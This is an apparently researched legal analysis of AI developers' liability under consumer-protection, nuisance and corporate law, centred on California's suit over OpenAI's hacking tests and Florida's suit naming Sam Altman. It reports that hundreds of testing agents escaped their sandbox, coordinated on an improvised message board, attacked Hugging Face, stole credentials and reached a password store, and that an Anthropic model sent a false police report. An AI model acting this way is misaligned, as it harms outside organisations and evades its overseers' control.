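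In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on a different kind of deception, warning that AI companies may mislead consumers if they secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological goals. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it for comment. According to Sayyed, the agency inferred from marketing lines such as "Like an expert in your pocket" that companies promise the best answers they can produce. Sayyed objects that these lines are puffery and that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence of what each company's customers believe.

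Other critics objected more broadly. Three digital-rights groups argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of truth. The groups supported the earlier cases, which dealt with specific claims about what products could do. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that reducing bias in a model deceives its users.

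The proposal concerns the accuracy of answers, but its method could extend to safety frameworks. The marketing lines it quotes include Anthropic's claim that the company trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". If the FTC can infer a promise about accuracy from that line, it would struggle to argue that "safe" implies no promise about safety. But the FTC is under orders not to burden AI innovation, so states will probably test this argument first.

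## What does California accuse OpenAI of in its 2026 lawsuit?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about how safely it tests its models and endangered people with those tests. The state sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, which apply to businesses of every kind, and apparently not under SB 53. It named two OpenAI entities as defendants but no executives. No court has ruled on the allegations.

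### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their ability accurately. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, and OpenAI meant to confine them to isolated test environments. Hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently in search of the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

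About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services. The agents also stole internal credentials and copied private code, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

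Most of the dates below up to July come from the campaign's review of the incident, which relies largely on OpenAI's own disclosures. The later dates come mainly from state officials.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff notice agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but do not grasp the significance |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the hacking test but advise that they do not have to stop it |
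| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair, and the attack on Hugging Face follows |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been hacked |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
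| November 16 | California sues |

The decisions of June 27 and July 7 matter most for a lawsuit because someone at OpenAI could have stopped the tests on either date. The campaign attributes the first decision to OpenAI's "responders" and the second to the company, but names no individuals.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI in late September, before California did. It asked a court to prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The group argued that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

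California first served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organizations. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

A lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to get evidence. Each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses to cooperate. The state could use these powers to find out who decided to resume testing on July 7, what that person knew, and whether anyone objected.

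Other governments have sued OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT. Florida sued in June, and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also mentions a suit by eight US states over harm to children and one by British Columbia. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting. California's case is unusual because it concerns OpenAI's internal tests, including tests of a model not yet available to the public.

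### What the state alleges

California's first accusation is that OpenAI misled its users and the public. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company repeatedly assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

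The complaint's introduction doesn't identify those policies. They could include the Preparedness Framework, although that is public, or security rules that OpenAI has never published. Breaking an unpublished rule could help prove that a public assurance was false, even though it doesn't in itself deceive customers, who never relied on the rule. For example, if a company tells the public that it monitors every test, but nobody does the monitoring that its staff rules require, those rules show that the company knew what monitoring would involve and didn't do it.

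According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on the tests involved in the incident. If the state can point to a clear earlier statement that OpenAI monitored all such tests, this admission will give it a strong argument that the statement was false.

The second part of the case is about danger and doesn't depend on any promise. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state rejects "rogue" AI as an explanation for the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

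The state presents the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents allegedly gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords. OpenAI also warned dozens of organizations that its agents had entered their systems, and the state alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

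The gap between 80 and 27 may be less damaging than it looks. A loss of control during testing might never affect anyone outside OpenAI, and the company may have used a narrower definition for its public count. The state would need to show that OpenAI left out incidents that its public statements implied were included.

Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state argues that far more disclosure is necessary because another loss of control could affect any service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. The accusation supports the state's request for court orders, since a judge may be less willing to trust a company to fix a problem if the company has hidden its extent.

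### Defendants and remedies

The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The state also sued "Does 1–100". California law lets a plaintiff use such placeholders for people or companies whose names or role in the events it doesn't yet know, and replace them with real names later. The state could therefore add an executive if it found evidence against one.

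For now, the state blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety. That claim suits a case against a company because the state can support it with evidence of decisions by many people, without identifying who made each one. OpenAI's vagueness about how it made its decisions therefore gives it little protection against this claim.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC answerable for compliance in California, but the state sued the two entities above that company instead.

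The case rests on two laws, the UCL and public nuisance law. Under the UCL, the state can challenge OpenAI's assurances as deceptive and its testing as unfair. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger everyone who uses an internet-connected computer, and that these people should not have to pay for protection.

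Neither law requires proof that OpenAI intended the attack, which helps explain why the state chose them. Hacking crimes generally require that a person knowingly or intentionally broke into a system, and nobody seems to have directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that the same attack would probably have been a federal crime if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately.

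The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to pay UCL penalties, return money it improperly obtained, and give up any profits from the violations.

If the court counted each incident as a violation, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 incidents, two defendants and $2,500 per violation), less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The state could ask for much more if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement. Lost profits would be hard to calculate because an unreleased model has not earned anything.

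A court order could matter far more than the money. OpenAI now decides how to monitor its tests and when a warning sign justifies stopping them. A judge could require continuous monitoring, a named officer's approval for each high-risk test, and prompt reports to the state. OpenAI could not change these rules without the judge's permission, and it could be held in contempt of court if it broke them.

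### Why not SB 53?

The suit doesn't appear to rely on SB 53, even to show an "unlawful" practice for its UCL claim. The complaint's caption and introduction don't cite SB 53, and neither do the accounts by Xinhua, Johnson and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The penalties those accounts describe come from the UCL.

One possible claim, that SB 53 required a report of the breach, was already weak. A state emergency official had told legislators in August that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The agents stole data and credentials, but nobody has reported the deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage that would normally make a loss of control reportable.

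The main exception, for models that deceive their developers, might have applied. The law excludes tests designed to provoke this sort of deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The state could have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI by coordinating through an unapproved channel. But it would also have had to show that their behavior demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is harder.

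The official's statement covered only the duty to report. OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework or by making false statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta has not publicly explained why he didn't bring these claims, but both would have been difficult.

Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the state can enforce under SB 53, applies largely to models deployed outside the company, while its Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. If so, the Frontier Governance Framework may have promised very little about the tests that went wrong, which would have left the state without a clear promise to enforce.

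A false-statement claim would have had to concern catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have replied that it was describing ordinary security for its tests. It could also have replied that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) does not limit claims to catastrophic risk and has no exception for reasonable, good-faith statements.

The case shows that general laws can cover conduct that a specialized law misses. California's legislators had to decide in advance which AI incidents were serious enough to report, and they set the threshold so high that the first widely known attack by escaped agents fell below it. Under the UCL and nuisance law, the state can argue afterward that a company's conduct was misleading or dangerous, and the company can't avoid that argument by promising less.

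General laws give companies little guidance about what safe testing requires, and the state can use them only once it learns of a problem. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators made this incident public, though SB 53 did not require them to.

### The restructuring agreements

California has another way to enforce OpenAI's promises. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change because they supervise charities. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments known as the restructuring agreements.

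The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more specific about who holds power over safety than any of OpenAI's frameworks. It gives that power to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the whole OpenAI group develops and deploys models. It names Zico Kolter as the committee's first chair under the new structure and bars the chair from sitting on the for-profit company's board. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

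On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same restriction and committee powers.

A breach of these terms would be hard to prove. The committee has the authority to stop a release but no obligation to, so doing nothing about the escaped agents would not have violated that term. The rule about the mission concerns directors' reasons for a decision, so the state would need evidence of what they considered. The rule also applies to directors, and employees may have made the June 27 and July 7 decisions without consulting them.

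The California memorandum also has a drafting problem. In it, OpenAI represents that the company's charter contains the rule about the mission. OpenAI could argue that it kept this promise by putting the rule in the charter, and that whether directors obeyed it is a separate question. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point but acknowledges that the charter contains the rule.

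Another term may be easier to enforce. OpenAI agreed to make senior leaders available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and to provide timely information about its operations before those meetings. If OpenAI concealed dozens of losses of control from the office, as the state alleges, it may have broken this promise. The state could prove a breach by comparing what OpenAI knew with what it disclosed, without showing what anyone was thinking.

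Only the California attorney general and OpenAI, as parties to the California memorandum, can directly enforce it. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, where the state filed its November suit. The memorandum sets no penalties, and because it is an agreement rather than a court order, a breach would not automatically be contempt. The attorney general would first have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken a term and that the court should order it to comply. Delaware's attorney general can act on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity.

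The state doesn't seem to have alleged that OpenAI breached these agreements. The complaint's caption and introduction don't mention them, although the accusation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety closely resembles a charge that it broke the rule about the mission. The omission doesn't prevent a later claim, because the attorney general reserved all rights in the memorandum.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Kolter said the company had not resisted. But the Not For Private Gain campaign could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes, and found no sign that it had dedicated staff. The campaign isn't neutral, since one of the groups behind it has sued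 OpenAI, but it credits the company with complying with several terms. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

### OpenAI's reply and the weak points in the case

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out" the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also described OpenAI's response to the incident as extensive and transparent. In a statement quoted by Smalley, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It promised to keep working with the attorney general.

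Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Platkin LLP cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in the November suit by four advocacy groups against OpenAI and four other developers.

This doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a prosecutor can sue one company without suing all of them, and OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. But it may help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unreasonable by industry standards. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading developers restrain models during tests mainly with other AI systems or written instructions. The state could answer that a widely known danger is easier to foresee, and that an entire industry can be careless.

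The deception claim depends on what OpenAI said. In the introduction to the complaint, the state describes OpenAI's assurances using the phrases "strict control" and "constant oversight", but it isn't quoting OpenAI. If the original statements were closer to "we take security seriously", OpenAI could call them puffery. It could also deny that its tests of unreleased models matter to customers, though that would be less convincing in the case of businesses that let its agents operate their computers.

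The nuisance claim depends less on OpenAI's wording but is more legally uncertain. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public-nuisance judgment against three companies for promoting lead paint for homes. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. California would have to persuade a judge that the public has a shared right to be safe from this kind of cyberattack, and that a series of separate break-ins interferes with that right.

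OpenAI will probably also argue that it has already fixed the problem, leaving nothing for a court to stop. More than 80 losses of control would make that argument less convincing, especially if some happened after the company had promised improvements. California alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" tested models without adequate safeguards, but also that the company may simply have missed the warning signs. Both can be true, since a company can know that a test is risky without knowing that agents have escaped. But a judge might order less drastic changes if the evidence points to mistakes rather than indifference.

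Bonta repeated the accusations in a November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). By early December, there were no reports of a ruling or a formal court response from OpenAI.

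## Can executives be held personally liable if no decision-maker is named?

Executives can be personally liable for a broken safety commitment even if their company never names a decision-maker. But the plaintiff has to connect each executive to the violation through something they did, knew or had the power to prevent. The company is responsible no matter who made the decision, so the lack of a named decision-maker mainly affects the liability of individuals.

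No court appears to have held an AI executive personally liable over a safety framework, so the legal tests come from other fields.

### How the law reaches an individual

The FTC can obtain an order against a person who took part directly in a company's deception or had the authority to control it. A federal appeals court applied this test in FTC v. Amy Travel Service (1989), a case about telephone sales of vacation vouchers, and other courts have followed it. A senior officer who helps make company policy usually has enough authority.

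To recover money from that person, the FTC must also prove that the person knew about the deception, didn't care whether the claim was true, or suspected fraud and avoided finding out. It doesn't have to prove that the person meant to cheat anyone.

To hold an officer personally liable for an injury, the plaintiff has to show that the officer personally committed, ordered or authorized the wrong, or knew of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to act. Authority alone is not enough. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association (1986). A resident of a condominium complex installed extra outdoor lights after a burglary. The board made her disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court let her sue the individual directors because they allegedly knew about the danger and made the decision themselves.

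California's UCL also requires personal participation, which can include helping someone else break the law. In People v. Toomey (1984), an appeals court upheld penalties against a company's president who had controlled its unlawful sales practices.

The harshest legal test comes from food safety. In the early 1970s, federal inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, had delegated sanitation to subordinates. A jury convicted him anyway, he was fined $250, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in United States v. Park (1975). The government needed to show only that Park had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, but failed to do so. Park could have avoided conviction by showing he was powerless to prevent it.

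This rule applies only where a statute allows it, and SB 53 doesn't seem to, since it penalizes only the developer. But courts have applied the rule outside criminal law, as a California appeals court did in People v. Roscoe (2008), which involved civil penalties for a leaking underground fuel tank. Legislators could make AI executives liable in the same way by adding officers to the list of people an AI safety law penalizes.

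### One release, three people

Suppose a developer promises not to release its most dangerous models without a certain safeguard. The safeguard isn't ready, but an internal review group with unnamed members recommends releasing a model anyway. The head of safety signs a public report claiming the company followed its framework, and the chief executive approves the release.

| Test | Chief executive | Head of safety | Member of the review group |
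|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order | Probably liable, with authority over both the release and the report | Probably liable for signing a false report | Probably not liable without a role in the report |
| FTC claim for money | Liable if they knew the report was false or avoided finding out | Probably liable if they knew the safeguard was missing | Rarely liable, since knowing about the safeguard is different from knowing about the false claim |
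| Injury suit | Liable if they approved the release carelessly and it caused the injury | Liable only if their own acts helped cause the injury | Possible, but it is hard to show that one person's advice mattered |
| UCL claim over the report | Liable if they approved or repeated the false claim | Probably liable | Liable only if they helped with the report |
| A statute that follows Park | Probably liable, because they could have stopped the release | Liable only if they had power to stop it or correct the problem | Liable only if their role gave them such power |

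Under deception law, the head of safety may face more legal risk than the people who recommended the release, because someone with little power over a launch can still sign a false statement about it. The SEC made a similar argument about statements to investors when it sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief. A head of safety who objects in writing and refuses to sign faces much less risk.

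Concealing a failure can expose an executive to greater liability than the failure itself. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a data breach. Prosecutors did not have to show that he was to blame for the breach.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida is trying to hold an AI chief executive personally liable. On June 1, 2026, it sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. It also mentions a separate criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

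In the civil suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT advised killers, encouraged suicides, made teenagers dependent on it, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The complaint mentions the Preparedness Framework in only one of 309 numbered paragraphs, so a verdict would not settle whether an executive is liable for breaking a safety framework. But a verdict could show what evidence a court needs to connect a chief executive to a decision about testing and release.

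Four of the ten counts rest on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. They cover unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception and the collection of children's data. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

Altman is a defendant in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. The state doesn't explain why. That count relies on OpenAI's marketing, such as the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and a fraud claim against Altman would normally need a specific false statement that he made or approved.

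Under the deceptive-practices act, the state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, four times the maximum under California's UCL. A violation can count as willful even if the defendant didn't know that the conduct was unfair or deceptive but should have. The state is also seeking damages and a permanent court order.

### What Altman is accused of doing

Some of the accusations against Altman would fit almost any chief executive. The state alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT" and chose which features went into production.

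The accusation about GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, is much more specific. According to the state, OpenAI learned that Google planned to release a new model that spring and moved its launch to the day before. It then evaluated GPT-4o in one week instead of the months the state says were necessary. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them". One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The state adds that staff were dismayed to see the Preparedness Framework, then a few months old, treated as an afterthought.

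The state also describes two earlier episodes. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, but the board found that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023, he allegedly told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

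If the state can prove these accounts, a vague decision process would do little to protect Altman from personal liability, because the accounts describe him personally deciding how much safety review a model got, whatever the company's documents said about committees.

### Where the case against Altman is weak

Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from news reports, including a *New Yorker* article about Altman. The state cites an article for the employee's remark about the party, but gives no separate source for the claim that Altman overruled anyone. The state will need emails, meeting records or testimony to prove that he did.

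The state also tends to accuse "Defendants" as a group, and its lists of unfair and unconscionable practices don't separate what Altman did from what the five OpenAI entities did. That could be a problem because a Florida appeals court held in KC Leisure v. Haber (2008) that an individual must have taken part directly in the improper dealings to be liable. Florida can answer that its statute requires courts to give weight to interpretations of the FTC Act, and that authority to control is enough for an FTC order.

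For the injury claims, the state has to connect Altman's decisions to harm in Florida. The state lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", but Ikner is not among them. Even if Altman cut the testing short, the state would have to show that longer testing would have found the relevant flaw and that OpenAI would have fixed it.

Altman, who lives in California, may also argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him. In Doe v. Thompson (1993), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff sue a Texas-based chief executive in Florida over an assault at one of his company's stores, because he had done his work elsewhere and on the company's behalf. The court left room for suits over fraud or other intentional misconduct, so the state's chances may depend on showing that Altman did more than run OpenAI from San Francisco.

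### OpenAI's defense so far

OpenAI first moved the suit to federal court, on July 2, arguing that the count about children's data really arose under federal privacy law. Florida called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September, federal judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court because the claims were based on state law, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported. The ruling didn't address whether OpenAI or Altman had done anything wrong.

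OpenAI has shown more of its likely defense in private litigation over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also relied on the First Amendment, which a victim's widow says cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These arguments would help Altman too, since he can hardly be liable for an injury if OpenAI did nothing wrong. He could also argue that he didn't personally cause the injury.

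On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and prevent the company from misrepresenting the product's safety. The state cites the Hugging Face breach and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents as evidence. The motion therefore concerns safety frameworks much more directly than the original complaint did.

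The state also used Altman's public statements against him. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if Altman "meant what he said about slowing down", he could join the request. Altman could reply that supporting an industry-wide slowdown is different from agreeing to an order that binds only his company.

Florida wants the injunction to cover Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An injunction against a company generally also binds officers who know about it, so naming Altman would matter more if he left to run another developer than while he runs OpenAI. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

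### Private suits and Musk's claims

Others had accused Altman of overruling safety staff before Florida did. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, made nearly the same allegation about GPT-4o when they sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman followed in California that November. One was over the death of Joshua Enneking, whom ChatGPT allegedly insulted and advised on buying a gun.

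The number of suits is weak evidence that the allegation is true, since they draw on many of the same press accounts. But each suit gives the plaintiffs a chance to obtain OpenAI's records and question Altman under oath, and a single revealing document about the GPT-4o launch could affect all of the suits.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, got his case against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to trial in spring 2026. He accused them of betraying the organization's charitable mission. Musk lost in May, when the jury found that he had waited too long to sue and the judge accepted its finding. The ruling did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had done anything wrong.

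The trial still produced evidence that other plaintiffs can use. Florida quotes former board member Tasha McCauley's testimony that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Such testimony may damage Altman's credibility, but it doesn't show who approved a particular release.

### Drizly and Zuckerberg

The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, shows how a missing decision-maker can count against a chief executive. A hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers in 2020, two years after an earlier incident exposed weaknesses in the company's security. The FTC named both Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. It alleged that he had hired senior executives for areas such as finance and marketing, but nobody senior to run information security.

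Rellas settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The FTC made the order final in January 2023. For ten years, if he runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, or is a senior officer responsible for security at one, he must make sure it has a security program. Christine Wilson, then a commissioner, objected to naming him because she thought the FTC was substituting its own judgment for a chief executive's about which problems deserve the most attention.

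By the same reasoning, an AI chief executive who put nobody in charge of a safety framework could be personally at fault for that omission. The argument would be weaker if the developer had a large safety staff and a review process, even a vague one.

The District of Columbia had less success with Mark Zuckerberg. It sued Facebook in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users. In 2021 the District tried to add Zuckerberg as a defendant, arguing that evidence from the case had revealed his personal role. A judge refused in March 2022 because the District had waited too long. The District then filed a separate suit against him, which also failed.

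In November 2024, a federal judge in California also dismissed claims by families who accused Zuckerberg of helping to conceal social media's dangers to children. The judge ruled that controlling Meta was not enough to make him liable, and that the families had not shown his personal participation in enough detail. Few chief executives have more control over a large company than Zuckerberg, so if authority alone won't support an injury claim against him, it probably won't support one against the head of an AI developer.

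### Whom does a vague decision path protect?

Mid-level employees get the most protection when it is unclear who made a decision. An outsider can't tell which members of a review group supported a release, so a plaintiff has little basis at first for naming any of them as defendants. Plaintiffs also have little reason to sue employees who may be more useful as witnesses.

The protection executives get when no decision-maker is named can disappear once a lawsuit gives the plaintiff access to records and witnesses. But finding the right person takes time, and legal deadlines keep running. The District of Columbia spent nearly three years on its case against Facebook before it tried to add Zuckerberg, even though his identity was already well known.

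If a framework doesn't say who decides, the obvious assumption is that the chief executive could have made the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Altman could try to avoid responsibility by showing that he designated someone else, but he would then have to identify that person. He might still be liable under the FTC's test for an order against an individual, because he kept the authority to intervene.

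Vagueness about who made a decision can help a chief executive in an injury or UCL case, where the plaintiff must prove participation. For example, nobody has publicly identified who made the June 27 and July 7 decisions that let OpenAI's tests continue before the Hugging Face breach. If Altman knew nothing about them, a plaintiff would struggle to show that he took part, however much power he had. A chief executive who arranged not to hear bad news would face more legal risk, since the FTC can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

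Anthropic's policy gives release decisions jointly to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, so a plaintiff would know to investigate both. Naming an office this way could make the safety job less attractive, though it could also make its holder more willing to object in writing. A clear record of the decision would help an officer who had opposed a release that the chief executive insisted on. Without one, the officer might have to rely on colleagues' memories.

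### Who pays?

Even an executive who loses a case may not pay much personally. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and many other American companies, lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and judgments in suits by outsiders. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. The rules are stricter when the company sues the officer. California law also generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs, which would help a junior member of a review group.

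Companies usually also buy directors' and officers' insurance. It typically pays for an executive's defense and for many settlements and judgments that the company can't or won't cover, but it excludes fraud once a court has finally found that fraud occurred. California also prohibits insurers from paying penalties or restitution in a suit by the attorney general under the state's Unfair Competition Law. An executive who lost such a case might have to rely on the company or pay personally.

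These protections make a money judgment less of a deterrent. An order like the one against Rellas is harder to pass on, because no company or insurer can obey it for an executive.

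## Can directors be liable for failing to oversee a safety framework?

Directors can be liable if they made no genuine attempt to find out whether their company was following its safety framework, or if they knew it was breaking the law and did nothing. They aren't liable for carelessness alone. No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI developer, and in other industries most such claims fail before trial. But SB 53 has given shareholders of AI developers a better argument, because a company that breaks its official framework now also breaks the law.

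### Two ways to fail

Most of the rules for a company's directors come from the state where it is incorporated, even if it operates elsewhere. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to the lawyer Patrick Meson, so Delaware's courts have shaped this area of law more than any others.

Lawyers often call the duty of oversight "Caremark", after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the test in Stone v. Ritter (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly" fail to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

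Both kinds of claim require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large companies' charters do, but not for bad faith.

Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, through a derivative suit. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, a shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Asking is futile if at least half of the directors couldn't judge the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must show futility with specific facts at the start of the case, before gaining the power to question witnesses.

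### Risks that a board can't leave to managers

For more than two decades after Caremark, Delaware judges rarely let these claims proceed. The turning point was the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it from managers. Blue Bell argued that it had to follow government food-safety rules and that inspectors visited its plants, but the court said this did not show any oversight by the board. It revived the suit because shareholders had plausibly alleged that the directors "failed to implement any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance" (opinion quoted in Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

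Two years later a judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 Max airliners had crashed twice, killing 346 people. The judge found that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). They alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and that it ignored warning signs between that crash and the second, in March 2019.

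Officers also have a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. A judge established this in a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks* explains that the claim against the company's head of human resources went ahead because he had allegedly ignored warning signs, but the claim against the directors failed because they had responded. An AI developer's head of safety could similarly be liable for hiding a skipped safeguard from the board, even if no director is. Liability still requires bad faith, and a court later dismissed a claim about bookkeeping problems against a former president of Segway.

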